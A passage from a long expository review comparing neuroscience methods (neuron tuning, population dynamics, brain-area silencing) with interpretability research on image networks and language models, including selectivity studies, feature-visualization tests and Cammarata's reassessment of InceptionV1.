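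Individual units are hard to interpret in such networks too. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* examined another network trained to choose between colour and motion, and found that 21.6 percent of its units responded both to the rule and to the sensory evidence. It classed about 45 percent more as mixed because they responded to both rules, both colours or both directions. This is a looser sense of "mixed", since a unit that responds to both red and green may respond only to colour. Even a complete list of these responses would not show how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next, which is how the network makes its decision in Mante's account.

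So finding colour-sensitive neurons in prefrontal cortex while a monkey judges motion doesn't show that colour is influencing its decision.

### Two kinds of explanation

David Barack and John Krakauer argued in 2021 that these results belong to a wider disagreement about what should count as an explanation of thought. They called one side Sherringtonian, after the reflex researcher Charles Sherrington. On this view, explaining an ability means identifying particular neurons, what each one computes, and which others it signals to. Hubel and Wiesel's account of simple and complex cells is this kind of explanation, and so is the account of the curve circuit in InceptionV1.

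Barack and Krakauer called the other side Hopfieldian, after John Hopfield, whose 1982 model of memory treats remembering as a whole network settling into a stable state. On this view, an explanation describes the space of possible activity in a population of neurons and how the activity moves through that space. Individual neurons and connections make the movement possible, but different sets of neurons could produce the same movement, so listing them doesn't explain it. Barack and Krakauer thought this approach more promising for cognition.

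He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to AI research, tracing representation engineering to the Hopfieldian view and contrasting it with mechanistic interpretability. They would keep both approaches, because each helps answer a different question about the same system. They also note that even the complete connectome of the worm *C. elegans* did not explain its behavior.

Population explanations have weaknesses too. When a monkey has to make one of two choices from two kinds of evidence, researchers have only a few variables to look for, so it isn't surprising that a few directions describe much of the activity they find. A few directions might not be enough for an animal doing something more complicated. A trajectory can also summarise activity accurately without causing the behaviour.

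Both kinds of description can also fit the same recordings. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal neurons responded only to number, only to order or only to the decision, and others responded to combinations. Across the population, a few dimensions represented the decision regardless of which numbers the monkey had seen, and a decoder could tell "same" from "different" for pairs of numbers it had not been trained on. The neurons that responded only to the decision fit Barlow's view, and the shared dimensions fit Barack and Krakauer's. Finding out which of these the monkey relies on would require changing the activity and seeing whether its judgements change.

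## Processing stages and inactivation experiments in the brain

Hubel and Wiesel's scheme covers two steps inside one area of the cortex. It could be extended to the rest of vision only if the visual areas formed a sequence in which each area builds on the one before. Anatomists can check this by tracing the fibres between areas, and physiologists by timing when each area responds. To find out what an area contributes, researchers have usually switched it off or destroyed it and seen what the animal could no longer do.

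### The wiring hierarchy

In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen collected published reports of connections among 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex. They counted 305 connections, or 31 percent of the 992 that would exist if every area sent fibres to every other.

Felleman and Van Essen worked out the order of the areas from the layers in which the fibres end. Fibres from V1 to the next area, V2, end mainly in the middle layer of the cortex, while fibres running back from V2 to V1 mostly avoid it. If connections of the first kind always lead up and those of the second kind always lead down, one can look for an arrangement of areas that fits them all. Their arrangement had ten levels of cortex, or fourteen levels in total with the retina and geniculate body at the bottom and two memory-related regions at the top.

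The diagram became the standard picture of the visual hierarchy, but it doesn't look much like InceptionV1, because most of the connections run in both directions, some skip levels, and several streams run side by side and exchange signals. About a tenth of the connections did not fit the scheme cleanly, though some of these may have been errors in the reports. In 1996 Claus Hilgetag and colleagues used a computer to search for other arrangements and found more than 100,000 that fit the data at least as well, so the anatomy supports the idea of levels but does not determine a single order.

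It also doesn't show what happens at each level. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) point out that anatomists drew most of the boundaries between these areas, and that neuroscientists still know little about how each area's output depends on its input.

### Timing and feedback

Response timing is better evidence for stages, at least for the first tenth of a second. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) measured how soon activity in different parts of the mouse brain showed which side of a screen a pattern was on. The geniculate body took about 34 milliseconds, V1 took 42, and two other visual areas took 57 and 78. Areas in the midbrain and hindbrain followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. The sequence isn't perfectly orderly, since another part of the thalamus responded at about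 the same time as V1.

After this first wave, signals from later areas and neighbouring neurons can change how neurons in earlier areas respond. In 2019 Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed monkeys two sets of photographs, one on which convolutional networks did well and one on which they did badly. The monkeys did well on both. In the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway for recognizing objects, the object could be identified from the neurons' joint activity about 30 milliseconds later for the pictures on which the networks did badly. A plausible explanation is that these pictures needed extra rounds of processing through recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier areas or around within one area. InceptionV1 has no such connections and takes the same number of steps for every picture.

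A researcher who starts near the eye can therefore explain V1's first response to an image without knowing much about higher areas. But V1's activity a little later may depend partly on how those areas have already processed the image.

### A brain-wide map of a decision

The timings come from a project of the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration whose members agreed to use the same task, equipment and analysis. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice. On each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. It got a drop of water if it succeeded, and a burst of noise and a short wait if it turned the wheel the wrong way. The contrast of the patch varied, and on some trials it was zero, which made the patch invisible. For dozens of trials in a row, the patch had an 80 percent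 chance of being on one particular side, so a mouse could make a reasonable guess without seeing it. The mice chose correctly on 81 percent of all trials and on 59 percent of those with an invisible patch.

The laboratories inserted thin silicon probes 699 times, covering 279 brain areas. They placed the probes on a grid, whereas earlier researchers had mostly recorded where they already expected to find something. The recordings contained 621,733 units, many of which combined signals from several neurons. Of the total, 75,708 units passed strict tests for being single neurons.

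To find neurons related to the choice, Meshulam and colleagues compared trials that were alike except for the direction in which the mouse turned the wheel. In the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4 percent of neurons fired differently depending on the coming choice. Only 0.5 percent fired differently depending on the patch's side in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. This figure may be low because many probes probably missed the neurons whose receptive fields included the patch.

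The choice-related neurons were in the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the midbrain and hindbrain, while the signals in many parts of the cortex, where most earlier studies had looked, were relatively weak. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and the cortex. Other signals were even more widespread. The researchers could decode the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 regions in their main analysis, and could tell from nearly every region whether the mouse had just received a reward, perhaps largely because the mouse was licking.

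The early visual responses look roughly like a hierarchy, but the choice signals don't. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the decision can't be made by only a few brain systems. Their recordings don't quite establish this, because an area may carry a choice signal without helping to make the choice. It might be preparing the paws to move or receiving a copy of another area's command. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell what each system contributes.

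### Silencing areas that carry decision signals

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, had already shown that a choice signal can be misleading. They trained two monkeys to watch a moving pattern for about a second and report its overall direction by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements. While a monkey watched, the firing of LIP neurons gradually rose or fell, and changed faster when the motion was stronger. This would be expected if LIP were adding up the evidence, and many neuroscientists thought it was.

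A neuron's choice probability measures how closely its firing is linked to the monkey's decision. Trials with an identical stimulus are grouped by the monkey's choice, and one trial is drawn at random from each group. The choice probability is the probability that the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in its preferred choice. A neuron unrelated to the choice scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70.

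Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for a few hours. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5 percent. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons didn't cover, so drowsiness couldn't explain the loss. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by 3.7 percent, which could easily be chance. The drug had clearly worked, because when the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. The researchers also looked for signs that the rest of the brain was compensating and found none.

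Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, challenged this result. They silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP, in four monkeys, and examined the first 100 trials separately. All four monkeys became less likely to choose the target on the affected side. This bias faded gradually and was nearly gone by 500 trials, though the neurons were still silent. It was also weaker in later sessions for the three monkeys that received muscimol. Two of these three still tended to ignore a treat on the affected side at the end of a session, so their recovery was limited to the task.

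Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that LIP can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it. They suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced too few neurons and used a conspicuous moving pattern that gave the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time. This is a good explanation of why Katz and colleagues found no bias. But neither study found a consistent loss of sensitivity, which is the most direct prediction if LIP adds up the evidence. Katz and colleagues had tried to rule out that the LIP in the other hemisphere was compensating by putting both targets on the affected side, and they still saw no clear change.

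Silencing a brain area is more informative when researchers first predict what would happen if the area had a particular function. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) tested whether the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps start eye movements, detects when there is enough evidence to stop deliberating. If it does, silencing one side should have the same effect as raising the threshold for one of the two targets. The monkey should choose that target less often and more slowly, and the threshold for the other target should not change. This prediction was specific enough that the results could have contradicted it, but they matched. The affected threshold rose by an estimated 31.9 percent, though this figure depends on a model of how monkeys decide.

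### Temporary and permanent damage

Silencing a brain area may make it look less important than it is if other areas can compensate. Experiments on songbirds show that silencing can also make an area look more important than it is.

A male zebra finch learns one courtship song and repeats it almost identically. An area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and a neighbouring area, Nif, sends it excitatory signals. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds. The birds soon sang, but their songs had lost their normal structure and resembled the babbling of young birds. The researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds. When these birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. They had not sung in the meantime, so they couldn't have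 relearned the song through practice.

Recordings from HVC explain the difference. The researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain in more birds while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped sharply at once, then returned to its normal background level over the following hours. The song was back to normal by the second day. In a computer model of HVC, letting neurons adjust their excitability when their input dropped was enough to restore the song. Otchy and colleagues infer that suddenly silencing Nif disrupts a circuit that can produce the song without Nif.

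They found the same pattern in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, muscimol in the motor cortex had ruined the rats' performance. The comparison began when an injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex and Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, decided to destroy it completely. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

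Results from permanent damage are also ambiguous. The finches show that a brain can manage without Nif after two days of adjustment, but Nif may still contribute to the song in a healthy bird. The birds recovered without practice, which rules out relearning, but HVC's automatic adjustment is itself a kind of compensation.

### Local and redundant plans in mice

Researchers can get around these ambiguities by silencing several parts, separately and together, while recording throughout. In 2016 Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda and colleagues did this in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) of mice. The mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited, then licked to the left or right. During the wait, activity in both halves of ALM predicted which way they would lick.

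Hu and colleagues describe three ways the brain might hold such a plan, and each implies a different result:

- Each half might maintain the plan alone, through its own recurrent connections. A half that loses its plan should then not get it back.
- Both halves might hold copies, so that either can restore the other. Silencing one half should then cause a brief disturbance, and silencing both should erase the plan.
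- The plan might exist only while both halves keep exchanging signals. Silencing either one should then erase it.

When the researchers silenced one half with light for part of the wait, its activity returned to the planned pattern soon after the light went off. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. After they cut the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, each half could still maintain the plan independently. The results favour redundant copies of the plan, with connections that let one half correct the other. Someone who silenced only the left half and measured only licking could easily have concluded that the left half played no part.

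ALM also depends on other brain regions. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that disrupting the cerebellum's output disturbs activity in ALM, but that this activity recovers quickly, even after disruption on both sides. Another part of the brain presumably still had the information, and the paper suggests other areas of cortex or the basal ganglia.

Researchers have more recently got further by asking what kind of error silencing should produce. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025), silencing ALM for 0.6 seconds made mice lick 0.47 seconds later on average, as if it had paused a timer. The team also recorded ALM's activity during the silencing, rather than infer what ALM computes from the delay alone. They had to keep the silencing short because strongly silenced neurons fired in a burst afterwards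 and triggered licks.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Nobody can check the results of all these experiments against a known answer. Jonas and Kording avoided this problem by experimenting on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers, because engineers already know how it works. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor without noise and remove any one of them.

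| Method | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent "types" | There is only one physical type |
| Removing each transistor in turn | 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped only one | No transistor is specialized for a game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | These transistors don't directly control brightness |
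| Comparing transistors with each other | Weak correlations in pairs, strong ones across the group | Simple connections can produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences, some false ones and some omissions | The true connections between the regions |
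| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | These signals are real but explain little of the processing |

An engineering student would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries out a simple operation such as adding two numbers, stores the result and fetches the next instruction. None of the methods uncovered this cycle. The removal experiment shows why. Jonas and Kording counted a game as broken if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame. Suppose only *Donkey Kong* needs a certain kind of addition before that point. Removing a transistor from the adding circuit then stops only *Donkey Kong*, and a researcher who doesn't know about adding circuits will think they have found a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

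The population method in the last row did no better than the study of single transistors, but people who blame interpretability's problems on its focus on single units often recommend population methods instead.

An obvious objection is that a brain is not a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording agree that brains are noisier and far more parallel, that a neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, and that evolution doesn't work like a small team of engineers. The Transmitter's *Reverse engineering neural circuits* adds that brain circuits contain highly specialized cells with regular patterns of connection, and that their hardware and software can't be separated as they can in a digital computer. Everything specific to *Donkey Kong* is in the program, so studying the chip's transistors was unlikely to reveal it. Studying a brain's wiring probably reveals more about what the brain does.

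Jonas and Kording answer that they see little reason to expect the methods to do better on a brain. They show that all of the methods can produce plausible, publishable-looking results that reflect very little understanding, though not that the methods must fail on a brain. A language model is somewhere between a brain and a microprocessor. Its weights contain what it has learned, as a brain's wiring does, but the text it reads also works partly like a program.

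### Why the methods weakened

Neuroscientists now have far more data than in 2017, but they analyse it with mostly similar tools, according to Mineault's (2026) review of a decade of large-scale neuroscience, *The Future of the Brain, past and present*. Ölveczky described his own difficulty in *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, October 2026). Early in his career, he could follow signals through the retina, or from one song area of a finch's brain to the next, and see a complex computation break down into simple steps. This approach did not work for the cortex. He now thinks that explaining complex behaviour will take new methods, and perhaps a new idea of what counts as understanding.

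His successes include birdsong, which does not involve vision. The retina and the song system both have a small number of specialized parts, connected largely in sequence. Early vision suited the classic methods for the same reason, and those methods worked less well where many areas share a function and send signals in both directions.

The method weakened most was inferring a neuron's function from what its activity correlates with. In V1, a researcher controls the stimulus and can test whether it drives the cell. Researchers can't control an animal's choice in the same way, and once a choice begins to form, signs of it appear all over the brain. Activity in LIP predicted the monkeys' decisions much better than activity in MT did, but inactivating LIP affected those decisions much less.

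Silencing experiments became less convincing because the rest of the brain reacts, either by taking over the silenced area's role or by breaking down. Visual areas also offer an unusually good control, since each patch of MT serves a patch of the visual field and the experimenter can move the stimulus outside it. Plans and rules have no such map, so experiments on them lack this control. Even in MT, silencing isn't entirely reliable, because in an earlier experiment cited by Jeurissen and colleagues, the brain compensated for the loss of MT within a single trial.

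Explaining one stage at a time works for the first wave of visual responses, but feedback and parallel pathways complicate it after that. The most successful experiments further from the eye, on the superior colliculus and ALM, still silenced particular areas, but they first set out rival explanations and chose measurements for which those explanations predicted different results. Such experiments are easier in an artificial network, where nothing heals and researchers can repeat a run exactly. Researchers could still blame the wrong part, the problem Gershman raised, because language models also partly compensate for a lost attention head.

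## How well detector methods worked on image networks

Detector methods had their best-known successes on image networks. These networks should be easier to test than brains, but the experiments on them seem at first to contradict each other.

### Whether selective units matter

In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind scored the units of several image classifiers by how much more strongly each one responded to one category of picture than to others. They switched units off and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. The selective units were no more important to accuracy than the others. Networks with more selective units did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse.

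The score, which they adapted from neuroscience, is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on its favourite category and μ_rest is its average activity on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every category scores 0, and one that responds to only one category scores 1.

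Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, saw two problems with removing units one at a time. Several units may do the same job, so losing one of them changes little. Removing a unit from a finished network also can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training. A network learns by reducing a number called the loss, which measures its errors, and they added a term for selectivity:

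loss = classification error − α × average SI

A negative α makes selectivity costly, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of a network at each setting.

Discouraging selectivity did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. In one network, trained on small photographs, accuracy rose by over 2 percent. In another, which sorts pictures into ten categories, the researchers cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. When they discouraged selectivity, it apparently didn't just move from single units into combinations of units, because even the most selective combinations they could find had become less selective.

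David Bau and colleagues reported results more favourable to detectors in 2020. In a network that classifies scenes, they found the units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts, including units that detect things like snow. When they switched off a small number of these units, the network became much worse at recognizing ski resorts, but its accuracy across all scenes barely changed.

These results are compatible, partly because overall accuracy can hide a large loss on one category. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and removing one unit lowers its accuracy on one of them by 50 percentage points. Its overall accuracy falls by 50/1,000, or 0.05 points, which is easy to miss. In 2018 Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy can also rise on some categories as it falls on others. The category that lost accuracy wasn't always the one the unit responded to most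 strongly, so a unit can matter even when its label doesn't show how.

Redundancy also explains some of the disagreement. Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues confirmed that removing single selective units does little, but when they removed more and more units together, selectivity did seem useful.

What a unit is selective for also matters. Curves appear in photographs of almost everything, so a curve detector might average 1.1 on its best category and 1.0 on the rest. Its class selectivity score is then 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, although it may be an excellent detector of curves. Training against class selectivity puts little pressure on a network to drop such a unit. According to Leavitt and Morcos, a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita found that removing units with a strong preference for one orientation, the property Hubel and Wiesel studied, did more damage than removing units with a weak one. The evidence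 against selectivity therefore applies mostly to "dog units" and "car units", and much less to detectors of edges and curves.

Finally, even if one network works without selective units, an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Similarly, although the finches sang without Nif, intact finches may still use it to sing.

### Units that respond to faces

Researchers who remove whole groups of units get clearer results. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks trained on natural photographs without category labels. The networks still developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. Disabling these groups caused different, separable recognition problems.

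*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports experiments on a model called Topo-Omni. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in the model's vision component impaired its perception of faces. Activating face-selective units biased it towards perceiving a face regardless of the picture it received. The researchers conclude that these units are necessary and sufficient for face perception in the model.

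A unit can pass such tests and still have a misleading name. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) looked for category-selective units in 35 networks, using the kind of pictures neuroscientists use to find selective areas in people. Every trained network had such units, and the untrained ones did not. They then compared the units with nine areas of the human brain on 515 other pictures. The median correlation for an area's overall responses was 0.71 between one person and another, and 0.56 between the networks and people. For the finer pattern of responses, the figures were 0.47 and 0.21.

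The human face area responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, and the area for scenes responds less when a scene contains people. The networks' units reproduced neither pattern. "Face unit" and "face area" fairly describe what each prefers, but someone who relied on the shared name would wrongly predict how they respond to some new pictures.

Hu and colleagues, who include Murty, cite related work by Dipani and Murty as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance. The lesion tests in Dipani and Murty's conference abstract support a narrower claim, that a network's selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the responses of human brain areas. This doesn't show whether the network needs those units to recognize anything.

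### Testing the pictures on people

For years, researchers mostly judged feature visualizations by whether they looked informative. When Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested them on people, the visualizations helped, but photographs that strongly activated the same unit helped at least as much.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million.

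When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time. Guessing gives 50 percent, so someone who knew the answer in 60 percent of cases and guessed in the rest would get the same score. Larger networks and training sets made practically no difference. People did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1, although the newer networks classify pictures far more accurately.

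Even the 80 percent figure overstates how interpretable the units are, because the two new photographs in the standard task were among the most and least activating in the whole collection. Performance dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs. Neuron 379 had the same weakness, since its strong responses were nearly all to curves but its weak ones were harder to describe.

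The task measures only whether untrained people can match pictures, and a specialist who studied a unit for a week might understand it much better. The task also doesn't test whether the rest of the network uses the unit.

Robert Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues then showed that an optimized image can be unrelated to what a unit normally does. Optimized images don't look much like photographs, so the team could build networks with extra units that distinguish the two. On photographs, the unit under study behaves as before, but anyone who visualizes it gets a picture that the designers chose in advance. Such a network has to be built deliberately, but the team also had a more worrying finding, that ordinary networks process optimized images quite differently from photographs. This makes it risky to assume that what excites a unit in one case explains its activity in the other.

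The case for the curve detectors is fairly strong because it rests on several kinds of evidence, including photographs, drawn curves and the weights themselves. Few other units in any network have been tested as thoroughly. *Curve Detectors* makes the strong claim that these neurons have no meaningful second function. It attributes their weak responses to edges and angles to the curve-detecting algorithm, which also responds partially to shapes that resemble curves.

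Combinations of units may be easier to interpret than single units, which are often hard to read. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored each unit by how similar its five most activating images were to one another. They then grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity and used each group to define a direction across many units. The directions scored higher than the units, and the result was much the same in three sets of brain recordings. However, the score agreed only moderately with human judgements, and only in early layers, so most of the analysis covers one early layer of one network. The score also relies on the assumption that images which activate an interpretable unit should look alike, which may not be true.

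### Cammarata's second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and the curve detectors, now thinks he and his colleagues misread their most famous failures. He makes this argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis. It was published in October 2026, while he was at the AI company Goodfire.

One of these failures was the neuron whose images showed cats, foxes and car bodies. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now says it detects a V shape common to cats and cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account, adds that flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also excite the neuron, while round things such as balls and wheels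 suppress it.

The earlier mistake happened because InceptionV1's training photographs contain many cats and dogs. An image optimized to excite a neuron therefore tends to pick up whiskers and fur, whether or not they are needed to excite it. Cammarata's team kept the optimization closer to the activity that real photographs produce. They also looked at what suppresses each neuron, not only what excites it.

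Flames and water jets are good evidence, because they share little with cats or cars except their outline. But Olah and colleagues had also listed cat legs among the things that excite this neuron, so the new description has to cover those too. A more convincing test would be the one Cammarata used on curves: draw the shape by itself, vary its angle and size, and see whether the response changes as predicted.

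The other failure was the circuit that *Zoom In* presented as superposition, in which a car signal spreads into several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. If the network were storing "car" in those neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it by responding to the particular combination that a car produces. Cammarata says that no later neuron does this. By his account, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, whether dogs or cars, and the signal then continues to the circuits for both. He says this was the only such circuit that he and Olah ever found, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second. This failure matters more than the V shape because it concerns how the network uses the neurons, not just what people see in the pictures.

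He then retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last-layer neurons had been easy to interpret. He kept its size and training photographs but adopted later design improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons in the new version are easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A single neuron covers many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while different neurons specialize in different cars in the larger ones.

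In an experiment that 高 describes, Cammarata cut the layer that contains the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. He found ten readable neurons with broader roles, including one for curves and loops in general. This is only limited evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't make a network pack unrelated features together. According to the theory of superposition, packing should occur mainly among features that rarely appear together, and curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph.

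Cammarata attributes most of the remaining puzzling mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, extends to related things, and then extends to things related to those. In one example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads along separate paths to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. This explanation is hard to test because a long enough chain of reasonable steps can connect almost any two things. Watching neurons develop during training, as Cammarata has done, partly addresses the problem. Predicting a neuron's next extension before it appears would be a stronger test.

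Reactions to the essay differed widely. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the leading models. His objection is a reason against generalizing from the findings on InceptionV1, which is tiny by comparison, but it doesn't cast doubt on the findings themselves.

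Cammarata's view also conflicts directly with the human study. He thinks newer designs made image networks more readable, and he reports that his team could explain over 99 percent of the last-layer neurons in ConvNeXt. Zimmermann and colleagues found ConvNeXt slightly less readable than InceptionV1. They could both be right, because Zimmermann's team tested non-specialists on units from many layers, while Cammarata's figure comes from specialists using newer tools on one layer. A fairly easy test would be to give people Zimmermann's task, including the harder version, with units from the retrained InceptionV1.

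Cammarata also claims that flawed evidence from image networks persuaded researchers to give up on neurons. If so, vision research misled the field by making researchers distrust single neurons when they should have kept studying them, which is the opposite of the mistake critics usually have in mind.

That can be only part of the explanation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give three reasons why researchers moved away from neurons: neurons responded to unrelated inputs, representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. *Zoom In* is one of several sources for the first reason, and the other two come from work on language models. Researchers might well have moved away from neurons even if nobody had misread the cat-and-car neuron.

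### Circuits in vision transformers

Vision researchers have also started to borrow methods from language research. Earlier work on circuits in image networks mostly looked for the neurons or channels that take part in a task, whereas language researchers came to focus on the connections between larger components, such as attention heads and MLPs. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applied this newer approach to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

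To find the circuit for zebras, for example, the method applies activation patching to one connection at a time:

1. Take a photograph that the model correctly classifies as a zebra. Make a copy in which an image generator has replaced the animal with plausible background.
2. Run the model on both versions and record what each component adds to the residual stream.
3. Choose one connection and replace the signal it carries from the zebra picture with the signal from the empty one. If the zebra score hardly falls relative to the other categories, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, undo it.
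4. Repeat this for the other connections. The ones that still carry the original signal form the circuit.

The first step is harder for pictures than for text. A researcher can change "France" to "Italy" in a sentence without changing anything else, but a zebra covers many patches, and crudely blanking them out might disrupt the model's output for reasons unrelated to zebras. There are also many connections to test, on the order of 12² × 12², or about 20,000, for a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Żukowska and colleagues reduced this number roughly twelvefold by treating all the heads in a layer as sharing one input.

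The researchers report circuits that preserve the model's accuracy with up to ten times fewer connections than those from earlier methods. They also used the circuits to change the behaviour of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Adding a misleading word to a picture can fool CLIP. The researchers found the circuit that carries the word's influence and reduced that influence by subtracting the corresponding direction from the circuit's activity.

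A method from language research therefore worked on images once the image model was also a transformer. But we learn little about detectors from its success. The circuit shows which connections are enough to recognize a zebra, and researchers still have to work out what each connected component computes.

### Separating the data from the method

InceptionV1 and a language model differ in both the kind of data they process and the design of the network. Researchers can use vision transformers to separate these differences. Suppose they applied one test of interpretability to three networks of similar size. The table shows how well the method should do under each explanation for its failures.

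| Network | The problem is text | The problem is the transformer design | The problem is the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network for images | Well | Well | Badly |
| Transformer for images | Well | Badly | Badly |
| Transformer for text | Badly | Badly | Badly |

Only the first pattern would show that the change from images to text makes the difference. Zimmermann and colleagues provide something close to the first two rows. Their vision transformer scored only a little below their convolutional networks on the easy task, which suggests that network design matters little. Scores dropped sharply on harder pictures, which suggests that the problem lies in the method.

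An equivalent experiment on text could show people passages that strongly and weakly activate a neuron, then ask which of two new passages activates it more. The new passages would have to be as extreme in their activations as the photographs were, or one test would be harder than the other. Even then, reading nine passages would take people longer than looking at nine pictures. An experiment that also switched off the neurons, and checked whether descriptions of them predicted what would change, would depend less on how quickly people read.

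Removing units gives conflicting results in language models too. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which units selective for linguistic features mattered more than others, and another in which removing OpenAI's sentiment neuron had no clear effect. Cammarata finds most neurons readable in large language models as well. If he is right, the detector method does well in all three rows, there is no bad fit to explain, and the earlier failures mostly reflect poor tools.

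## Single neurons in language models

Someone who claims to understand a neuron in a language model may mean that they can describe it, predict its activity, or use it to explain the model's behaviour. If the neuron seems to be about Colorado, describing it means saying what the passages that excite it have in common. A good enough description may also let a researcher predict how strongly the neuron will fire on a new passage. Explaining behaviour means showing, for example, that the model answers "Denver" partly because the neuron fired. A neuron can be easy to describe but hard to predict, or easy to predict but have little effect on the model's behaviour. People on both sides of the argument over neurons have sometimes tested one of these abilities and drawn conclusions about another.

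### Early failures

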